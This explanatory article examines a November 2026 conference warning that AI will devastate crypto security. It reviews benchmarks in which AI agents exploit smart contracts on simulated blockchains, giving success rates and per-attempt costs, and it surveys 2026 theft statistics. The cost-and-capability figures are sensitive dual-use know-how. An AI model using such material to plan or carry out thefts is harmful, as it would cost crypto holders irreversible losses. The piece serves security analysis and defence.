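# The November 2026 warning that AI will make the next year "a slaughterhouse" for crypto security

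## What the Anchorage executive said, and the background needed to judge it

On 18 November 2026 the crypto news site Decrypt reported that an executive of Anchorage Digital, a US bank that holds cryptocurrency for institutions, had said AI would make the next 12 months "a slaughterhouse" for crypto security. The speaker was almost certainly Anchorage co-founder Diogo Mónica. He was on a panel with Michael Coates, chief information security officer of the Solana Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Solana blockchain. The panel was part of Breakpoint, Solana's annual conference, held at Olympia London from 15 to 17 November. It was the conference's first year in the UK, and the organisers expected more than 8,000 people from over 100 countries, according to the Solana Foundation's *The Token Supercycle Is Here* (2026).

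Cryptocurrencies are digital assets whose record of ownership, the blockchain, is kept on many independent computers instead of by a bank. People have been stealing them for about as long as they have had value, but the autumn of 2026 was unusually bad. In *Crypto survived cybersecurity awareness month… just*, Harrison (2026) reported more than 50 crypto hacks in October. The month ended with a theft from the exchange Binance that Harrison called the biggest theft of any kind in history, so the panel's audience already had reason to worry about security.

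### The four claims

The fullest account of the panel is Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), a short article that the site's software wrote from Decrypt's story. Between them, Decrypt's headline and the Basis Desk article contain four claims:

1. Over the past three to six months, AI tools went from finding bugs to writing complete exploits and carrying out multi-step intrusions on their own (Mónica).
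2. Attacks now take far less skill and money, which exposes smaller projects to opportunistic thieves (Coates).
3. State-backed hackers, above all North Korean ones, remain a persistent threat alongside this (both speakers, with most of the detail from Coates).
4. AI will make the next 12 months far worse for crypto security (Mónica, by way of Decrypt's headline).

The first claim needs two definitions. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do what its owners did not intend. An exploit is a working attack that uses one. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are separate steps, and a person or program can be good at one and poor at the other.

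Mónica's claim also has three parts. The first is the date, three to six months before the conference, or between mid-May and mid-August 2026. The second is that AI can write exploits, which can be a fairly contained job when the target is one program with public code. The third is that AI can carry out a multi-step intrusion, in which an attacker gets onto one machine inside a company, works out what else it connects to, gains further access and eventually reaches something worth stealing. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little supervision, would have to recover from its own mistakes throughout. Evidence that AI can write exploits is therefore weak evidence that it can run an intrusion. If AI tools were already writing working exploits in 2025, Mónica was wrong about when the change happened but right that it happened, which is what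 matters to anyone with money at risk.

Coates's claim is about the economics of attacks. Suppose an attempt on a target costs an attacker *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields *V* if it works. The attempt is worth making when *pV* > *C*. For example, with invented figures of $20,000 for expert time and a one-in-ten chance of success, only targets holding more than $200,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $200, the threshold falls to $2,000. Many small projects hold amounts between those two thresholds, and until now their best protection may have been that skilled attackers didn't think them worth the effort.

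If Coates is right, the number of thefts should rise, and many of the new ones should be small. The total stolen in a year is a poor guide because a few enormous thefts dominate it. Cheaper tools also help defenders, since a small project can use the same AI to check its own code before a thief does. That would raise *C* again or lower *p*, and the claim as reported doesn't account for it.

The third claim is the least novel of the four and has the least to do with AI. North Korean groups were stealing crypto on a large scale years before AI could write an exploit. According to Basis Desk, their methods include deepfake video calls, which use AI, and taking jobs at crypto firms under false pretences, which doesn't require it. The distinction between this claim and the first matters because, by Coates's own figures, roughly $6 billion of the more than $7.5 billion stolen during the year came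 from Binance alone, in a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Citing the $7.5 billion as a measure of AI's effect on crypto security therefore requires evidence that AI enabled the Binance theft.

Neither account gives a measure for the forecast, and the choice of measure could decide whether it comes true. If "worse" means more dollars stolen, the year to November 2027 has to exceed a year that already contains the largest theft on record. It could fall well short of that total even if thieves emptied three times as many projects. If "worse" means more victims, the forecast is much easier to meet. The fairest reading is probably that many more firms and projects will lose money to attackers than in the previous 12 months, mainly because of AI, though this still doesn't specify how many more.

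### How good the reporting is

Decrypt's headline quotes only two words from the speaker, "a slaughterhouse", and identifies the speaker only as an "Anchorage Exec". The rest of the headline, including the 12 months and the claim that AI will be the cause, is Decrypt's paraphrase. The Basis Desk article contains the word only in its link to Decrypt. Attributing the word to Mónica is a strong inference, based only on his being the one person from Anchorage named in that article.

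Neither Decrypt's headline nor the summary gives the full sentence containing "slaughterhouse", or the question that prompted it. That context could matter quite a lot, because the headline would fit a prediction about small projects that refuse to change their habits, but also a far bolder one about the whole industry. The day of the panel is missing too. It may have been the second day, which the Solana Foundation had devoted partly to AI agents, but that's a guess.

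Software may also have processed the speakers' remarks twice before they reached the reader. Decrypt's byline for the story is "Decrypt Agent", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a program wrote or drafted it. Basis Desk labels its article AI-generated, names a human editor with oversight, and describes a machine check of the text against its only source, Decrypt's story. That check can catch errors that Basis Desk's software introduced, but not errors already in Decrypt's story.

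The check is also imperfect. The body of the article attributes the point about lower technical barriers to Coates, while the list of key points at the top attributes it to Mónica. The headline calls both men "security chiefs", which describes Coates's job but not Mónica's. These errors are small, and the background facts that other sources cover, such as the conference and Coates's post, are correct. The first three claims are likely to be close in substance to what the two men said, but their exact wording is not very reliable. The fourth claim is based on a headline.

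### The speakers and what they stand to gain

Anchorage Digital is a custodian, a firm that holds clients' crypto and the means of spending it. According to the Milken Institute's *Diogo Mónica*, a speaker biography that reflects his position in 2024, it was the first crypto-native bank in the US to hold a federal charter. Mónica was its president before he became a general partner at Haun Ventures, a crypto venture capital firm, and he stayed on at Anchorage as executive chairman. The Basis Desk article calls him only a co-founder, so it is unclear whether he still held both posts in November 2026. He previously led platform security at the payments company Square, now Block, where he worked on infrastructure that came to move more than $200 billion a year. He also led security at Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs.

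Coates was newer to crypto's problems, or at least to this job. He announced his appointment to the newly created post on 7 July 2026, four months before the panel. Solana Compass' *Solana Foundation Names Michael Coates as Its First Chief Information Security Officer* describes his two decades in security, including time as head of security at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and as Twitter's first chief information security officer.

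Both had something to promote. Custodians tell clients that holding crypto is dangerous and that they should pay a specialist to do it, so a frightening forecast from a custodian's co-founder is also an advertisement. Mónica spent part of the panel describing Anchorage's own precautions. Coates recommended the Solana Foundation's security standard and credited its AI tools with preventing losses. The two organisations also have business in common, so this was a friendly setting for Anchorage. According to Noda, writing on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden, Western Union's chief executive confirmed in April 2026 that the company would launch a dollar stablecoin (a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value) on Solana, with Anchorage Digital Bank as the issuer.

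But some incentives discourage alarm. A venture investor in crypto companies does badly if institutions decide that crypto is too unsafe to use, and so does a foundation that exists to get people to use its blockchain. Telling a hall full of prospective customers that a "slaughterhouse" is coming could put them off buying.

In August 2026 Mike Belshe, chief executive of another custodian, BitGo, publicly challenged the AI company Anthropic to steal 100 bitcoin, worth about $6 million. According to International Business Times UK's *Bitgo CEO Challenges Anthropic To Steal $6M in Bitcoin* (2026), Belshe doubted that the cybersecurity feats of Anthropic's model Claude amounted to real-world hacking. His challenge was also marketing, since it implied that BitGo's vault is safe. Belshe sells much the same service as Mónica but drew roughly the opposite conclusion, so commercial interest can't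 determine a custodian's view of AI. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because a professional custodian's vault is about the hardest target in crypto. If Belshe's bitcoin is never stolen, that would reassure BitGo's clients, but a small lending project couldn't infer anything from it about its own chances.

Commercial interest probably does affect the choice of words. People on conference panels favor vivid language, and "slaughterhouse" deserves more skepticism than the statement about what AI tools can now do, which other people can measure.

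### Keys, wallets and custodians

A blockchain is in effect a public list of how much each address may spend. Each address has a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from it, and this is what a thief has to get hold of. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest networks, the key is a whole number chosen at random from about 2^256 possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so guessing it is hopeless. Software uses the private key to calculate a second number, the public key, and from that the address. This calculation is quick, but the system is secure only if reversing it is infeasible.

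To make a payment, the owner's software writes a message, for instance that 2 units should go from address A to address B. It combines the message with the private key to produce a signature, a number that only someone with that key could have produced for that exact message. The software sends out both, and the computers that run the network use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If it does, and A has the funds, the network records the transfer without checking who the sender is or whether they intended the payment.

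Whoever can sign with the private key controls the funds. A thief can copy the key, or can break into the system that signs on the owner's behalf without ever seeing the key. According to Coates, the second route was the one used at Binance. A thief can also trick the owner into signing the wrong message, which the network accepts because the signature is genuine.

This leaves owners with a trade-off between convenience and security. A hot wallet is a store of crypto connected to the internet so its owner can sign payments quickly. A cold wallet stays offline. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026), an expert compared hot wallets to money for everyday use and cold wallets to savings, and pointed out that each can have its own authentication and protections, so one breach doesn't have to expose everything. Offline storage helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee safety. According to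 Harrison, thieves used spyware implants in October 2026 to drain $90 million from Ledger devices, small gadgets that people buy to keep their keys off internet-connected computers.

Most institutions, and many ordinary people, would rather not look after keys, so they use a custodian. A custodian typically keeps most of the assets in cold storage, requires several people or machines to approve a large payment, and limits where the money can go. Exchanges are custodians too. The balance a customer sees on an exchange is an entry in the company's database, and the company holds the keys to the coins. This spares millions of people the risk of losing a key, but it also means that a few signing systems control all their money. Partly for this reason, small thefts from individuals and billion-dollar thefts from exchanges are different crimes, and AI could make one much easier while barely affecting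 the other.

### Smart contracts and DeFi

Some crypto is held in smart contracts, with no person or company holding the key. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules, usually with publicly readable code. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, means lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts. People in crypto generally use "protocol" to mean one of these services, as Coates did in his remarks on smaller protocols.

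A lending service, for example, might let anyone who deposits $150 worth of one asset borrow $100 worth of another. If the deposit loses too much value, the contract sells it to cover the loan. The service appeals to users because it can run at any hour without anyone reviewing applications, but this also makes it vulnerable, because the contract applies its rules exactly as written. If the code omits a check or contains a calculation error, the contract will pay out on a request that a bank clerk would have questioned. Many of these programs hold large sums but have very small teams behind them. The news site CryptoSlate lists this mismatch among the reasons blockchains are exposed to fast, autonomous AI.

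### Why stolen crypto seldom comes back

CryptoSlate also lists instant, irreversible settlement, which is probably the biggest difference between crypto and ordinary banking. A bank can reverse a fraudulent card payment. It may hold a large wire transfer for review, and the banks at both ends know who their customers are and must obey court orders. A blockchain has no operator with the authority to reverse a payment. Once the network has recorded it, only someone with the private key to the receiving address can return the money.

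The speed of thefts makes this worse. Thieves took $285 million from Drift Protocol, a DeFi service on Solana, after a six-month operation. The theft itself took 12 minutes, according to Noda, so a defender who needed an hour to notice it would have been too late.

Crypto transfers are hard to reverse, but not impossible. The company behind a stablecoin can usually freeze its tokens at a given address. Because the ledger is public, investigators can also follow stolen coins from address to address and warn an exchange, which can freeze them if they turn up in a customer's account. The people who run a network can even agree to change its records. Most of the Ethereum community did so in 2016, after a thief took about a third of the ether in a fund called The DAO, but a minority kept using the old ledger, and the two networks have been separate ever since. A rescue like that can't be counted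 on, so in practice security in crypto has to work before the payment goes out.

### Three routes to theft

A thief can break the cryptography, deceive the people, or find a flaw in the code.

Breaking the cryptography would mean working backwards from public information to a private key, or forging a signature without one. This would be by far the most damaging of the three routes, because it requires no careless employee or faulty contract and could put every address that relies on the same mathematics at risk at once. The usual worry is quantum computers, and Coates has said Solana is evaluating cryptography designed to withstand them. None of the panel's four claims depends on this route.

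Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving someone who already has access. The target might be a developer who installs a poisoned tool, or an executive who approves a payment after a call from someone who appears to be a colleague. The theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 is the standard example of how different this is from breaking a blockchain. According to Currency News' *AI won't crack the blockchain. It'll burn everything else* (2026), the blockchain worked as designed, and the weakness lay in the software, workflows and human approvals around the money. Most big thefts similarly combine deception to get in with software to complete the theft, which makes them hard to categorize afterwards.

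Coates seems to worry more about attacks on people. In August, CoinDesk's *Solana Foundation's new CISO warns AI is making crypto scams more convincing* (2026) reported his view that crypto's largest threats increasingly come from AI-powered social engineering and stolen credentials, as attackers turn from protocols to the people who run them. This differs somewhat from Mónica's emphasis on exploits and autonomous intrusions. Both views can be true, but the threats require different defences, since auditing a smart contract doesn't protect an employee from being deceived on a fake video call.

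Flawed code can lead to theft whether it is in a smart contract, a wallet app, an exchange website, a signing server or a tool that developers download. Anyone, including an AI model, can typically read a smart contract's code and see how much money it holds. To see the code of most of the other software, an attacker usually needs some access to the company's systems first. Success is also unusually easy to test with a smart contract, because an exploit either moves the funds or doesn't. Researchers can run that test on a private copy of a blockchain without risking real money, so they have been able to measure AI's skill most directly at exploiting smart contracts.

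## How well AI finds and exploits flaws in crypto code

Researchers usually test AI agents on real thefts. They make a private copy of a blockchain as it stood just before the theft, give an agent the address of the vulnerable contract and some programming tools, and let it try to take the money again. The copy has the same code and balances, so an exploit that works there would probably have worked on the real blockchain at the time. Most of the tests below take their cases from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of several hundred past exploits.

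Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, ran an early version of this test with a system called A1. It lets a language model read a contract, write an exploit, run it on the copy and use the result to improve the next attempt, up to five times. They chose 36 contracts that thieves had emptied between April 2021 and April 2025, and ran six models twice on each. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the 36. A1 exploited 17 (63%) of the 27 contracts from an older benchmark. ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that searches for flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs, exploited 10 of the 27.

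OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average of $3.59 a run, while the three cheapest models succeeded in 15% to 18% of theirs for ten cents or less a run. A single contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million in simulated takings.

So AI could already write working exploits for some smart contracts in mid-2025, about a year before the change Mónica described. The main reservation is that a model may have learned about these thefts in training, since they were old and had public write-ups. Only five of the 36 happened after the training data for OpenAI's o3 ended.

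### Where the $1.22 figure comes from

People discussing AI and crypto theft often cite a figure of $1.22. It comes from Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built the SCONE-bench benchmark with Anthropic and published their results in December 2025.

The benchmark consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets an hour to find and exploit the flaw, with no hint about it. Each model had eight attempts per contract, and the researchers counted the best one. Between them, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

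Scoring a model on the best of eight attempts is a reasonable way to measure what a thief could do with it, because a thief can practise on a private copy as often as they like and needs only one exploit that works. But the score makes the model look more reliable than it is. If a single attempt works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time.

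Because models might remember thefts from their training data, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts that happened after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, exploited 13 of 20 contracts from these later thefts and took $3.7 million. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2% of the recent contracts in the benchmark.

The $1.22 figure comes from a different experiment in the same project. In October 2025 the researchers ran two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. All the contracts were on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, and each had at least $1,000 of tradable value behind it. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

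Having GPT-5 check one contract once cost $1.22 on average, and almost every check found nothing. Finding a contract it could exploit cost $1,738. Neither figure includes the time of the people who built the system.

The experiment provides figures for the inequality behind Coates's claim, that an attempt is worth making when *pV* > *C*. Across all 2,849 contracts, the simulated takings averaged $1.30 per attempt, and each attempt cost an average of $1.22. A thief who had done the same thing for real and managed to collect everything would have made $218. That is a very small profit, but the model used is now more than a year old. Xiao and colleagues regard their costs as a rough upper bound, because a thief could screen out unpromising contracts first. They also found that the amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit, which largely determines the cost, had fallen by about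 70% over four generations of Claude.

Gervais and Zhou reached a compatible answer with a different method. They estimated that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of the kind A1 can exploit, an attacker breaks even when the average exploit is worth about $6,000. They put a defender's break-even point ten times higher, at $60,000. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the attacker. At $3.59 a run, with one contract in 1,000 vulnerable and a 63% success rate on those, each successful exploit costs about $5,700.

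Both estimates depend heavily on how common exploitable flaws are, which nobody knows very precisely. In the October experiment, GPT-5 found roughly one per 1,400 contracts. The true rate must be at least that high, because a single model may have missed some.

### Whether finding or exploiting is the harder step

According to Mónica, AI tools could find flaws before they could exploit them. For smart contracts, results from one prominent benchmark suggested nearly the opposite.

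OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presented a test that OpenAI built with Paradigm, a crypto investment firm. The test uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them open competitions to find problems in a project's code. Unlike SCONE-bench, it includes many flaws that may never have cost anyone money, and the agents work on a blank private blockchain instead of a copy of a real one. Its three tasks are to find the flaws, fix them, and exploit them. On the exploit task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month, scored 71.0%, while GPT-5, about six months older, scored 33.3%.

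The agents did worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The best one found about 46%, and EVMbench concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck. Its own experiment supported this, as an agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when a human gave it hints about the flaw.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, too late to be in the training data of any model they tested, and ran their tests in the following weeks. The best agent found 65% of the flaws. But when they asked five agents to carry out the whole theft in each of the 22 cases, all 110 attempts failed.

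That zero is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where an older model had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts from start to finish. The most likely explanation is that the set-ups differed. SCONE-bench agents started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency and had tools for trading tokens, as well as their eight attempts. Peng and colleagues required agents to assemble the tokens an attack needed and end with a profit. If so, the agents in early 2026 often understood what was wrong with a contract but failed to arrange the funding and trades needed to exploit it. This is a real limitation, but better tools or a somewhat better model could remove it quickly.

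EVMbench itself also has problems. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the dataset and identified at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenAI acknowledges other limits, including that widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than those in audit competitions and may be harder to exploit.

Almost everyone running these tests has a stake in the results. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models, while OpenZeppelin and BlockSec, which employs a co-author of the retest, sell expertise that a good enough model would replace. The two sides disagree about EVMbench in the way you would expect from their interests. I trust the raw results from both sides more than either side's interpretation of what they mean for auditors.

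### What newer models can do

By summer, the models in all of these tests were out of date. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, is a larger test that covers 541 real thefts on nine blockchains from 2020 to 2026. Its exploit task used 200 of these thefts. Agents had 30 minutes per case and worked on copies of the blockchains with the real balances.

The researchers told the agents what type of flaw each contract had and which function contained it, because they wanted to measure exploit-writing separately from discovery. An agent that takes half as much as the original thief gets half a point, and taking more than the thief earns nothing extra, so the score isn't the share of contracts exploited.

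| Model | Exploit score | Simulated takings | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | $9.2 million | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | $24.2 million | $3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | $10.7 million | $14.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |

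The jump from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, to GPT-5.4 is much larger than any later one. The score barely changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the takings more than doubled and the cost fell. Takings are a noisy measure, however. The median theft in the full dataset was worth $49,000 and the mean $2.1 million, so success on a few large cases can greatly increase a model's total.

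DeepSeek V4 Pro may be the most important row for Coates's claim. Anyone, including a thief, can download this model and run it without the developer's supervision, and it did nearly as well as the best models at 37 cents a case. Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safety filters off where possible, through programmes that give trusted researchers more access. An ordinary customer who asked GPT-5.5 or Claude to empty a contract might well get a refusal.

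In the same study, Opus 4.7's score for finding flaws fell from 36.3% to 20.9% on thefts from 2025 onwards, which shouldn't be in the models' training data. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Training data about a theft seems to help a model recognize the flaw much more than it helps with writing a working exploit.

Anthropic has reported the highest result so far on recent contracts. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated SCONE-bench in May with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, exploited all 12 within eight attempts and took $35 million in simulated money. The next-best model took about $20 million. The models had to find the flaws themselves, unlike the agents in CyberChainBench.

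Twelve contracts is a small sample, and after a perfect score it can't measure much further improvement. Cheng and colleagues estimated that simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.3 months in the original study. At that rate takings would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, from $35 million to trillions of dollars. All existing smart contracts hold something over $100 billion, so the growth has to slow down soon. The trend still shows that a score from 2025 is a bad guide to what a model could do in late 2026.

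### What a simulated theft leaves out

Nobody defends the copy of a blockchain used in testing, whereas some real projects watch for suspicious payments and can pause their contracts. This difference probably matters less for smart contracts than it would for a company's network, because most exploits finish in a single transaction, before anyone can react. Nearly all the cases in CyberChainBench are of this kind, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether AI could carry out slower attacks, such as those that take over a project's voting system.

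The copy of the blockchain also has no rival thieves. Other people acted almost immediately on both of the new flaws that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 found in October 2025. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from one, and a real attacker used the other to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it. Live blockchains also have automated traders that watch for profitable transactions and try to get in first. If cheap AI scanning becomes common, many thieves will look for the same flaws, and the average thief's income could fall even if victims lose just as much.

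For now, there is usually time to look for a flaw before someone exploits it. Gervais and Zhou examined 19 past thefts and found that in about half of them, the flaw had been open for more than 24 days before it was used. With more scanning, both thieves and defenders should find flaws sooner.

The simulations include only part of the process of cashing out. An agent typically has to sell stolen tokens for the blockchain's main currency, so a token nobody wants to buy counts for little. But the agent doesn't have to turn the proceeds into spendable money while investigators trace the coins and exchanges freeze accounts. That step can be most of the work in a theft of hundreds of millions of dollars, though it may be only a minor nuisance in a $5,000 theft.

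Agents in SCONE-bench start with a million units of currency, but this distorts the results much less than it appears to. DeFi services offer flash loans, which let anyone borrow a huge sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction, so a thief with little money can often carry out the same attacks as a rich one. An agent could still get the extra step of arranging the loan wrong.

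The benchmarks contain only flawed contracts, and all the flaws are in code. Xiao and colleagues excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception. An exchange could therefore learn very little from a perfect SCONE-bench score about whether AI could get into its signing system.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, unusually, withheld it from general release. It gave access to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software before such models became common. Crypto exchanges were among the companies that sought access. Anthropic said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance questions*.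 Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported on the day of the announcement that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The evidence that AI can exploit flaws is stronger than the evidence that it can find them. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into exploits that took full control of that program. No other model did this with any of the flaws under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw 157 times, while Claude Opus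 4.6, released two months earlier, did so 15 times. These targets are much harder than most smart contracts, and they matter to crypto because staff at exchanges and custodians use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else.

Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), largely agreed. It combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The review was more doubtful about the model's ability to find flaws. At 21 large organisations, records of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview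 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

This fits Mónica's distinction quite well. AI was already good at finding flaws in browsers and operating systems, and the big change in 2026 was that it could exploit them. His date is a little late for the first model that could do so, which came in April, but it is closer if he meant when such tools reached more people. For smart contracts, the change had started in 2025.

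His claim about multi-step intrusions has weaker support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network where every other model had failed, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* noted that the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own, and a large custodian's network ought to be hardened.

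Later models have improved on this, though less dramatically. On a benchmark by the security company Irregular that tests complete attacks, Epoch AI listed success rates of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, dated 1 September, describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available and has safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards.

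By the time of the Breakpoint panel, the public could use a model of this class, but safeguards restricted its use for hacking. How much that restrains thieves depends on how well the safeguards hold and how soon models without them become as capable. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027, which is the first half of the year Mónica warned about.

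### The Coldcard theft and the Zcash flaw

Coldcard is an offline hardware wallet for bitcoin, like the Ledger. In the summer of 2026, thieves took bitcoin from Coldcard users, apparently because of a fault in how the device generated random numbers. According to *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* (Jungco, 2026), suspected losses had reached $88.6 million from 4,585 addresses by 3 August, an average of about $19,000 per address. The total later approached $100 million.

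A private key is practically impossible to guess only if the wallet generated it at random. If the way it generates keys is predictable, a computer may be able to search through the likely ones, even if the device has never been connected to the internet. Updating a faulty device doesn't fix the keys it has already made, so owners have to move their coins to new ones.

The fault had been there for about five years. A podcast has since claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found it in 8 minutes, and that an open model found it in 20 minutes for about $2. Neither figure is surprising given the benchmark results, where agents spend a few dollars and less than half an hour on a contract. But the figures mean little unless we know what the models were told. After the theft, everyone knew that Coldcard had a problem with its random numbers, and checking a specific piece of code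 for one kind of fault is far easier than working out whether a whole device is safe. Epoch AI noted a similar claim from the startup AISLE, that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

A more convincing test would give the old code to a model whose training ended before the theft, without mentioning random numbers. It would also include several sound wallets to measure how often the model raised false alarms. If a model passed at $2 a wallet, it would be fair to say that anyone could have prevented the theft for that amount.

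Even then, a successful search after the theft would show only that AI could have helped the thief. A skilled person could have found the fault without AI at any point in those five years. The theft came a few months after a large improvement in AI's hacking ability, which is suggestive, but a single theft is very weak evidence of a trend.

AI also reportedly helped find a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that lets people hide the amounts they send. That supports the claim that AI can find flaws in mature crypto code, but not the claim that thieves are using it to write exploits. Losses are also harder to rule out when amounts are hidden. Anyone can see bitcoin leaving 4,585 addresses, but a flaw in the hidden part of a ledger might let someone create coins without any owner noticing money missing.

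## The crypto thefts of 2026, and whether AI caused them

If thieves began using AI to write exploits, the number of thefts should have gone up, and in 2026 it did. TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen crypto, counted 207 hacks in the first half of the year, up from 83 in the first half of 2025 and the most it had ever recorded in six months, according to its report *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. But the amount stolen fell by more than half, from $2.3 billion to $972 million, because the 2025 figure included the Bybit hack and nothing on that scale happened in early 2026.

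The median loss was about $219,000, but a few huge thefts raised the mean to $4.7 million. Thieves used flaws in smart contracts in 125 of the 207 cases, but these thefts accounted for only a small share of the money. Attacks on what TRM calls infrastructure, chiefly private keys and the systems that sign payments, made up about 15% of the thefts but 76% of the losses.

### Why the counts disagree

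Several other security companies keep their own counts, including the auditors behind CertiK's *Hack3D* and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report*.

| Period | Counted by | Thefts | Sum lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | TRM Labs | 83 | $2.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million |
| First half of 2026 | CertiK | 344 | $1.31 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Hacken | 67 | $764 million |
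| July to September 2026 | Hacken | 107 | $1.18 billion |

From April to June, Hacken counted 67 thefts, TRM 123, and a third tally 222, according to EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026). The amounts stolen differ far less, with Hacken's total at $764 million and the third tally's working out to about $820 million. A tally is unlikely to miss a $290 million theft, but it includes a $20,000 theft only if someone notices it and considers it big enough to count.

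The number of thefts is the right figure for testing Coates's claim, but it is also the one that depends most on who is counting. The safest comparison is between one company's count and its own earlier count, and even that can mislead. Blockaid, another security company, verified 212 exploits in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, according to Unchained. That implies it verified only about 62 in 2025, fewer than TRM found in half the time. So some of the increase is probably due to Blockaid getting better at spotting thefts.

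Two of the counts also presumably used the same data, so they are not independent. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reported that Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws in crypto code, published a half-year total of 207 thefts and $972 million. Those figures exactly match TRM's.

Estimates of the money lost in 2025 range from more than $2.7 billion (TRM, in Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*) to about $4 billion (Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report*). The tracing company Chainalysis put it at more than $3.4 billion (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*).

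At the end of September, before the Binance theft, 2026 was heading for a broadly similar total. CertiK put October's losses at about $6.5 billion and the year's at about $9.2 billion, both including phishing, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). That leaves about $2.7 billion for the first nine months. Companies froze or returned $3.03 billion of October's losses.

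### Drift and KelpDAO

April had more thefts than any month before it. SolanaFloor's *Are We Securing the Wrong Layer?* counts 29, against a previous record of 16, set in January. The thefts from Drift Protocol and KelpDAO accounted for most of the money stolen. The third largest, from Rhea, was worth $18 million.

Drift lost $285 million by TRM Labs' estimate and $295 million by SolanaFloor's. The thieves posed as a quantitative trading firm and spent months getting to know Drift's contributors. People acting for them met Drift employees in person, which may be a first for North Korean crypto theft, according to TRM's *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*.

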